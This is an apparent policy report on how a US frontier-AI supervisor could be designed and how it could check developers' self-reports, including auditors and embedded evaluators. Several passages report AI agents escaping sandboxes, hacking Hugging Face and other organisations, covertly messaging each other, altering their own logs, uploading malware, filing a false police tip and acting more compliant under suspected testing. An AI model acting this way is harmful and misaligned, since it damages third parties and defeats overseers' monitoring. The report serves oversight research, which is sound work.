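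The comparison with credit ratings only partly fits this design, because a bond issuer could switch agencies, while a developer could not avoid a compulsory levy by going elsewhere. The levy would not remove the conflict entirely, since some developers, such as Google, also sell computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations article goes further and proposes that only money from outside the industry should fund decisions about what counts as "safe", while companies pay for shared testing tools.

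Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, raised a more fundamental objection in a September 2026 paper for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, arguing that self-regulation cannot replace public oversight. American financial regulation lends this view some support, since the SEC has its own examiners, who inspect brokers directly as well as inspecting FINRA. If Congress created the industry body but gave the government agency above it only a small staff, the agency would depend on the body for information, just as the body would depend on the developers.

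Thomas's main reply is that Congress could let government agencies match the industry's pay and write rules quickly, but does not. Thomas is right about the pay, but the OCC, which is funded by fees, already sets salaries outside the normal civil service scale. A government AI agency with the same arrangements would still pay far less than the developers, though the gap would be smaller than Thomas implies.

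### Google's version and the Treasury's

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal regulation in June 2026, but only Google's adopted FINRA's structure. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing a standards body with industry funding, federal oversight and a board of independent technical experts. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Submission would be voluntary at first, then mandatory for any frontier model released in the United States once the process was shown to work.

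Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all praised the plan. Their support is useful because a voluntary phase cannot work without it. It is also a reason for some caution, since it may mean they don't expect the supervisor to refuse them very often.

Hassabis would choose board members for their scientific eminence. Thomas thinks judgement and a talent for adversarial oversight matter more, and compares the ideal governor to an activist investor. The Silicon Valley Bank case supports Thomas's view, since the bank's supervisors lacked resolve more than knowledge.

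Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would resemble FINRA and report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan. It would give Wall Street as well as Silicon Valley a part in setting safety standards, since banks had become worried about AI-assisted hacking. Banks would be a useful counterweight to Silicon Valley on security because they are potential victims, but they have no special interest in preventing a pandemic. It was unclear what tests the regulator would run, how it would be funded or what the SEC would do.

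David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still advised the president, opposed the general direction. Just after a strong new Chinese model appeared, he blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by demanding government approval of models. A draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation circulated inside the administration but had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. An executive order could not have made membership compulsory. Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary version, protected from antitrust law, and buy AI only from companies that followed its standards.

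### What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for

OpenAI's June blueprint proposes that Congress combine the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois safety laws into a federal law that would override state law. CAISI would test each frontier model before release, and an outside auditor would check each large developer every year. Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

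The developer would have to submit to CAISI's test, but CAISI could not block the release. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without the result. The strength of the rule would therefore depend on how many staff CAISI had. If five developers each released a model every two months and the deadline were 30 days, CAISI would usually have two or three evaluations running at once, and more if the companies released at the same time. A developer that wanted a weaker check could lobby for a smaller CAISI budget.

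Khan also notes that the blueprint leaves "severe risk" undefined, although several duties depend on it. CAISI would develop many of the missing tests with the companies it would measure. The companies would also hire their own auditors, which is much closer to the credit-rating arrangement than Thomas's levy is. With only about five leading developers, Khan thinks a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private auditing industry.

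Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, was much tougher. It compared AI models to aircraft and would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. In October, however, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would have let the government stop a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not have required evaluators to be licensed. It would also have overridden some state laws.

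The court requirement would have protected companies from the kind of pressure they faced in June. But it would also have made the power almost useless for ordinary supervision, because very few of the weaknesses examiners find are imminent catastrophes. The standard is stricter than even the bank regulators' new enforcement standard, which requires only that future harm be likely.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since retreated from parts of the text. In a post on X on 7 December, he said the company should not have presented the document as if it were a complete bill and that its override of state law was too broad, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He said federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states could exceed, and denied that Anthropic had given up on stricter regulation.

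The post restated the programme that Amodei (2026) had set out a week earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess their risks, undergo testing and auditing, and give outside evaluators access similar to employees'. A waiting period would slow the use of each new model to build its successor, and regulators could delay or block models on safety grounds. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that the law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, whereas Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself.

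### Too weak or self-serving?

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) welcomes the essay but thinks it falls far short. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate one. If that is right, no American supervisor could be enough by itself, however powerful. A supervisor would still matter for an agreement, because the United States would need a way to prove that its own companies were complying.

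Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters for the design of a supervisor because people who expect good engineering to solve most problems will be content with evaluators and short delays, while those who doubt it will want an official who can withhold approval for a year.

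Other critics suspect the company's motives. Axios reported that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative National Review, Terry (2026) notes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Amodei had already acknowledged such accusations in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

Some parts of the plan deserve more suspicion than others. Compulsory audits cost small developers proportionately more than large ones, so they could help the leaders. The waiting period most disadvantages the company with the best model for AI research, which may well be Anthropic. A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, so it makes sense for it to ask for a longer wait once the law binds everyone. Anthropic could be right about such a law even if it has a commercial interest in it.

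### How the designs compare

| | Wills's government supervisor | Drug-style licence | Thomas's industry body | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Law barring large training runs without supervision | Law barring release without approval | Law making membership compulsory | Federal law replacing state safety laws |
| Who is covered | Developers above a compute threshold | Whoever submits each product | Owners of models above 10²⁶ operations | Large developers, threshold undefined |
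| Access | Reports, documents, meetings, staff | Results of required tests | Audits of the whole life of a model | Tests before release and yearly audits |
| Power over a model | Delay, change or revoke a licence | Veto | Tests a model must pass; the agency can suspend it | None |
| Funding and pay | Government salaries | Government salaries, partly from applicants' fees | Levy on computing power; about $1 million for engineers | Government salaries; developers hire auditors |
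| Who picks the leaders | The government | The president, with Senate approval | Industry and independent governors jointly | The Commerce Department |
| Main defence against capture | Rotation, cooling-off periods, peer review | Outside scientists who advise on the evidence | Independent majority, and an agency that can step in | Published reports and outside audits |

An important difference between the proposals is what happens when the overseer is late, short of staff or afraid of a dispute. Under a drug-style licence, or Thomas's rule that a model must pass its tests before use, the model stays off the market. Under Wills's scheme, the developer can release it unless the supervisor steps in. Under OpenAI's, the developer can release it whatever the evaluator finds. Anthropic's circulated bill would have required the government to go to court before it could stop a release.

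The history of bank supervision suggests that this default matters more than the supervisor's formal powers. The Fed had ample legal power over Silicon Valley Bank but did not use it for more than a year. Under an approval requirement, a supervisor's hesitation would hurt the company, which would complain loudly, whereas hesitation to use a power to intervene hurts the public, which will not know about it.

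A strict default also has drawbacks, since an understaffed agency could hold up a useful medical model for months and companies would press it for quick approval. A reasonable compromise would be to let ordinary updates through automatically and hold back any model that crossed a specified danger threshold until a named official had signed a decision. The official would have to decide by a fixed deadline, which they could extend once by giving written reasons.

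### Where Washington stands

None of these bodies exists. On 4 October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

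The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government about break-ins and other failures. The leaders told companies they would not tolerate late warnings.

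For now that warning is based mainly on the accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", and Fortune describes it as a way for companies to police themselves. It lacks the compulsory membership, rules with legal force and oversight by a government agency that make FINRA work.

Clayton may be open to something firmer. He chaired the SEC during Trump's first term (Combs 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*), so he knows how the government oversees FINRA. Bessent, who wrote the stalled plan, is also a member. But every leader of the task force serves at the president's pleasure, so it would be an odd place to put a supervisor meant to resist political pressure.

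Congress would have to pass a law to create any supervisor that developers must submit to. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. Safety advocates told reporters in October that Anthropic's text was weaker than the main bill before Congress. On 30 November, Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled. Democrats take control of the House and Senate in January and have promised to act, but the president could veto what they pass.

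Khan warns that if one bill both overrode state law and created a federal evaluator, companies could be free of California's rules long before anyone in Washington could test their models. Congress can override state law in one sentence, but building a competent evaluator takes years. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state laws in force until the new supervisor had fully examined every developer it covered.

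## How can a supervisor check what a developer reports?

Under any of these designs, the supervisor would still get most of its information from the companies. Bank examiners can compare what managers tell them with loan files and market prices. At a frontier developer, the people who write the report often trained the model, chose its tests and control the only logs of what it did.

### What developers report

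| Self-report | What it covers | How it can mislead without a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a network | The company picks an uninformative test or gives the model too little help to do its best |
| Safeguard tests | Whether filters and training stop misuse | The tests cover the public product but miss other routes to the model |
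| Risk reports | The company's overall judgement of the danger | The company overlooks a risk or blacks out an awkward passage |
| Incident notices | Things that went wrong | The company has not noticed, or misunderstands the cause |
| Internal-use reports | How staff use unreleased models | A short summary hides which tasks the models do unwatched |

A company can easily get a reassuring result by running the wrong test. In 1937 the laboratory of an American drug company, S.E. Massengill, checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and cleared it for sale. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, recounts the case because it led Congress to require evidence that new drugs were safe.

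A developer can also run the right test half-heartedly. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor tools and too little time. Drawing out everything a model can do, which researchers call elicitation, takes skilled staff and a lot of computing power, and a team that hopes for a low score can stop early. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the agents mainly responsible were using an enormous amount of reasoning effort, in some cases far more than OpenAI's public products allow. A tester using ordinary settings might have seen nothing alarming.

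Some models behave differently when they suspect a test. Upstox, an Indian financial news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 generally became more compliant when it suspected scrutiny. Anthropic said it had other ways of checking, including tools for inspecting the model's internal workings, and did not think this was hiding important problems. In August 2026 the company discovered that an early version of the same model had broken into other organisations' systems in January. Anthropic accepts that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious, though test awareness may not have been the reason.

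Anthropic was more cautious about Claude Haiku 4.5, withholding the full results of one set of tests because the model had so often remarked that it was being tested, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. An openly withheld result is easier for a supervisor to handle than a misleading one, because an examiner can ask to see it.

Silent omissions are harder to spot. Before publishing its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented what the company knew. The model took 24 minutes and called the section it reviewed largely faithful, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But it objected that the company had blacked out an entire incident, one of the most informative about its models' behaviour. Anthropic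 published the criticism but kept the incident secret. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), considered the report moderately good news, provided that the company was not silently leaving out the worst. An examiner with the same access as Mythos 5 could check for such omissions.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages in an internal file store on 12 May and reached the internet on 26 May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A team at the company noticed both activities in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

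The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI found out on 20 July that the attackers were its own agents.

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI went public. Within a day it found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The company had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they attacked real organisations. The first search missed some records. Staff did not find the January break-in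 until about seven months later, while gathering files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

The false police tip was a smaller matter. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had set to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might know something about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam.

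These cases show that a company can be late to discover what happened and that its first explanation can be unreliable. They do not suggest that developers routinely lie, since both companies published long and embarrassing accounts once they knew what had happened. In July Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it said the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote.

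Outsiders saw only parts of what happened. Hugging Face saw an intrusion, and the police had a spam message. PyPI, the public library of Python software, automatically removed a malicious package that Mythos 5 had uploaded, but 15 computers had already run it. Two of the organisations that Claude had attacked noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the intrusion to OpenAI, but hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have connected the other events to an AI developer.

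Outsiders who asked did not learn much more. The American congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not told him how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year. The company had assured him that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the attacks, and he replied that nobody could evaluate this claim without the logs. A week later Anthropic gave a better but still self-reported answer by publishing one transcript and the results of its own tests, in which one public model's filters would have blocked the three main incidents.

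### Checks, from a form to a hidden test

The least intrusive check is a **standard form**. For each test, every developer would give the exact model version, the safeguards in place, the tools and effort allowed, and any related tests it had started and dropped. For each incident, the developer would say which logs it had searched and how. An examiner will notice a blank box much sooner than a missing paragraph in a 186-page report. Casar had to write to Anthropic to ask what period and which kinds of test its 141,006 runs covered.

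A **signed statement** by a named executive puts that person at risk if they lie. Since 2002 American chief executives have had to certify their companies' accounts, and they can face up to 20 years in prison for a wilfully false certificate. Having to sign deters lies and gives the executive a reason to ask awkward questions first. But an executive at Anthropic could honestly have signed a statement in June that they knew of no break-ins. The statement should therefore also specify which records the company examined, by what method and up to what date.

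**Sampling documents and logs** works well for common failings, such as missing approvals, but badly for rare ones. The three incidents in Anthropic's first search involved six of the 141,006 runs. An examiner who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of picking at least one of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Examiners would need software to search the logs, and agents can fool it. One kind of monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the PyPI attack because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. At OpenAI, agents worked on altering the logs of their own actions.

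Records of network traffic are harder for an agent to dispute, provided the company stores them where agents cannot reach them. An examiner could start by asking the company to explain every connection between a supposedly sealed test and the public internet.

**Interviews** can reveal things that one part of a company knows and another does not. The leaders who handled OpenAI's security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board that colleagues had noticed in May, so the evaluations resumed. An examiner who asked a dozen engineers about the strangest thing they had seen a model do recently might well have heard about it. Staff may say less if they expect their managers to learn who spoke, which is one reason whistleblower protection matters.

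Rerunning a test with some details changed shows whether the result depends on them. In experiments on its own incidents, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript after editing the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the targets were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The original transcript alone would have suggested that the model believed it was in a simulation. An examiner would need the exact model and test environment to repeat such work, so the law would have to require companies to keep both for a fixed period.

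Comparing developers might have been the most useful check in 2026. Anthropic looked for incidents because a rival had disclosed a similar failure, and it found the first three within a day. A supervisor could make such checks routine by asking every developer the same question as soon as one reports a serious incident.

**Direct testing**, the most intrusive check, lets the supervisor ask the model questions that the company has never seen. It removes the company's control over the choice of test, but the supervisor can find only the problems it thinks to test for. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real, and government testers might not have thought of one either. When the company later built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about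 30% of the time. Official testing also carries risks, since Britain's AI Security Institute reported an incident during its testing of Mythos 5.

### Checking a claim about biological weapons

If a developer reports that its new model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, a supervisor would first have to settle what "meaningful" means. That depends on whether the person is a biology student or a trained virologist, and on whether the model is compared with a search engine or with last year's models.

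The result of a safety assessment can depend on how the developer defines the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" the people it worries about, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold, The Next Web reported. A supervisor that recorded only whether a model had passed would miss the change in definition.

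Next the supervisor would need evidence about the model's ability. It would ask for every biology test the company had run, including abandoned ones, and repeat a sample of them on a version trained not to refuse dangerous requests. It would also add unpublished questions written by its own biologists.

Written questions test knowledge, but an attacker also needs practical skill. A better test would have untrained volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, half of them with the model and half with only the internet. Such trials have to be large. If 10% of the internet group succeeded and the model doubled that to 20%, a trial with 40 people in each group would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 200 people in each group. A company could therefore run the small trial and truthfully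 report no statistically significant help, even if the model had doubled the success rate.

If the model has the ability, the developer's claim depends on safeguards, and the supervisor has to check that they work everywhere. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people produced 133 million exchanges there. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging. Many of the firms that supplied the contractors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about.

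Anthropic later used a model to scan the conversations. Staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that had no obvious innocent explanation, such as deliberate safety testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the company's February 2026 risk report had not considered these platforms. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

The filters on the public product could have passed testing throughout those eleven months. To find the gap, an examiner would have needed a list of every route to the models. The examiner could then have sent a harmless test request, designed to trigger the filter, through each route to check whether the system blocked and logged it.

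After these checks, the supervisor could vouch only for a narrower claim than the original. It could say that, on a given date and with given safeguards, novices in a trial of a stated size did better by no more than a stated margin.

### Safety cases

A developer can set out its reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides them into four parts: an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

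In one illustrative safety case, the objective is a chance of less than one in ten million per year that a model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the model could not do that much harm even if it tried, because it does not reach any of the dangerous capability levels on a list. The case allows for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts people use with the model, after which the developer must write a new one.

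Nobody could confirm a probability that small by observation, because doing so would take about 30 million years of use without a disaster. The estimated probability depends on the list of capabilities being complete and its thresholds being low enough. Writing the argument down at least lets a reviewer see which parts to challenge.

Anthropic has moved in this direction. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. They published METR's independent review alongside it. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* set out its argument about sabotage as numbered claims. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had no complaint about how that report presented the available evidence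 on AI that automates AI research. But METR thought the report's argument on that topic missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

Critics in other industries say that safety cases create false assurance, because good ones are very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Safety cases for AI are probably harder to review. METR could find a gap in the developer's reasoning because the developer had written that reasoning down, but the developer had not mentioned the contractor platforms. Few people outside the companies could find a flaw in a technical argument about what a model's internal activity reveals, and a supervisor that cannot find a flaw in an argument will struggle to reject it.

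*Certified Safe* suggests a partial remedy based on how American officials certify aircraft. While the model is still training, the regulator lists the requirements it must meet, and the developer plans an experiment for each. Officials then verify the experiments. Asking a company to show that its model cannot do a particular thing takes less expertise than finding the flaw in a finished argument. But this process would miss any danger that isn't on the list.

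### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

A supervisor without enough experts might rely on outside auditors, as OpenAI's blueprint proposes. The best evidence on how to arrange this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many polluting factories had to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's environmental regulator on 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new auditing system and left the rest under the old one.

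Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff repeated the measurements at randomly chosen plants, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings. Staff also repeated measurements at plants under the old system, to learn the true pollution levels.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants responded to the new system by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

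The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements mattered most. It also concerned a quantity with a right answer, which a second technician could measure a few weeks later, whereas an auditor's judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its users cannot be checked that way. Random assignment would be difficult in AI, because only a few organisations can do the work and some have contracts with the developers. Central payment would be much easier to copy, for instance through Thomas's levy on computing power. Repeat checks would suit capability tests well, because a second team can rerun them.

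Recent proposals for auditing frontier developers deal mostly with how deep an audit should go. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive ways for an outsider to check whether a company follows its own safety framework, and warn about security risks and cost. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. With such levels, the public would know how much assurance an auditor's approval provides, which it can't learn from a statement that a company "passed".

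An auditor's independence also depends on who sets the scope. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, another outside research group. METR took no payment from OpenAI, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), so it did not have the financial incentive that corrupted Gujarat's auditors. But OpenAI chose the investigators and asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs OpenAI's staff had missed in May and June.

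## What have evaluators inside the companies been able to establish?

The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days working at OpenAI. Until 2026, outside evaluators had rarely worked inside a developer. They usually tested a model through an online interface shortly before its release. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with access to its systems, documents and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to host such evaluators in the autumn of 2026, and these teams are now the closest thing American AI companies have to resident examiners.

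### Why testing the model is not enough

Tests through an interface show what customers might do with a model, but they reveal little about how the company uses it. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR criticised treating unreleased systems as completely safe. Work summarised in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* gives a commercial reason to expect the problem to grow. Skilled researchers are an AI company's scarcest resource, so a company gains a lot by using its best models for AI research. The most advanced systems may therefore exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them.

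When a developer's engineers use an unreleased model to write and run code all day, the danger depends on which servers the model can reach, what the engineers ask it to do and whether anyone reads the alarms. An evaluator with access only to the model cannot find out any of this. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that if the company built a copy of its systems for remote testing, the evaluator would struggle to tell whether the copy was accurate, and the real systems change all the time.

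Working on site can also be more secure, because remote evaluators need passwords and keys that attackers can steal. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys, which gave access to public models, and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they saw nothing sensitive. A similar theft would be much more serious if the key gave access to an unreleased model.

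Developers have reasons to hesitate before letting evaluators in. Evaluators may overhear trade secrets unrelated to their work, and their notes can become evidence in court. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that invites evaluators in could create the same kind of evidence against itself, while a rival that keeps them out would not, so a voluntary scheme partly penalises the companies that join it. The worry about secrets is easier to deal with. Charnock and colleagues suggest barring evaluators from joining a competitor for a period, which might make them less of a risk than the developer's own engineers, who can often go straight to a rival.

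The paper, from the research organisation GovAI, divides the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of AI agents used inside the company, limits on what those agents can do, whether models behave as intended | All three at first, more later |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | The same access as employees who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
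| How long do they stay? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after incidents, or unannounced | Always present, with extra investigations after serious incidents |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree all of them in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a bare statement, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
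| Whom do they warn? | Nobody, a senior employee, the board or a government | The senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government if both fail |

Charnock and colleagues mention clauses that would let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish, as one way to reassure developers. If companies could withdraw after reading a draft, the public would mostly see favorable reviews. Evaluators should at least be free to announce that a company withdrew.

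### The first attempts

In March 2026 METR reported on the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. One of its employees spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that the company did not know about. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. In October it reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee also found new weaknesses.

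These exercises take few resources and have worked both times, so there is good reason to run more. They are better at proving that a system has flaws than that it is sound. If one person had found nothing in three weeks, that would have been weak evidence that the system was sound, since a capable model might search for longer.

The Hugging Face investigation showed how much evaluators depend on what a company gives them. METR and Redwood could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. There were so many transcripts that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. But they noticed gaps in the first set of transcripts and obtained a fuller one, which would have taken longer to arrange from outside the company.

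METR also tried assessing companies as a whole. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether AI agents inside the participating companies had the means, motive and opportunity to operate without human knowledge or permission. Evaluators combined their own tests with information the companies shared and the results of the exercise at Anthropic. METR intends to repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for a new model. The assessment resembles a bank supervisor's horizontal examination, except that each company decided whether to take part and what to share.

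### From pledges to contracts

In his September essay, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September, and Elon Musk and Satya Nadella expressed general support.

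The accord that executives signed at the White House later that month was looser. Companies promised to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A company could arguably keep that promise by paying a consultancy to review a single document. The administration preferred the industry to police itself, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, and one White House official said of the developers' leaders that "these people are not 12-year-olds".

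Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees would have access like that of Anthropic's own staff and would publish their own risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto the reports but can require narrow redactions. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. These other evaluators get less access and more limited publishing rights.

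OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and the research organisation Transluce on 16 November. Apollo Research will investigate whether models might secretly work against the company. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside neural networks, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

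| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers |
| Scope | Risk assessments of the company's models and practices | Four claims, such as that training did not reward models for subverting controls |
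| Publication | METR publishes its own findings | Two reports, including questions Apollo could not assess |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also accepted an unusual restriction that bars it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it in some other way. If an engineer said that a manager had switched off a monitor for a week, but OpenAI declined to confirm this and the logs did not show it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. There is a decent reason for the rule, because staff can be mistaken and a published rumour could do real damage. Bank examiners also check what employees tell them against documents, but they do not need the bank's agreement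 before relying on it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Judging by the published terms, that seems right. A company could defend starting with limited projects, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. But an evaluator who may examine only one run cannot pursue a worrying lead in the next. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

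### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the most ambitious inside investigation so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build better models might advance faster than anyone can check the results.

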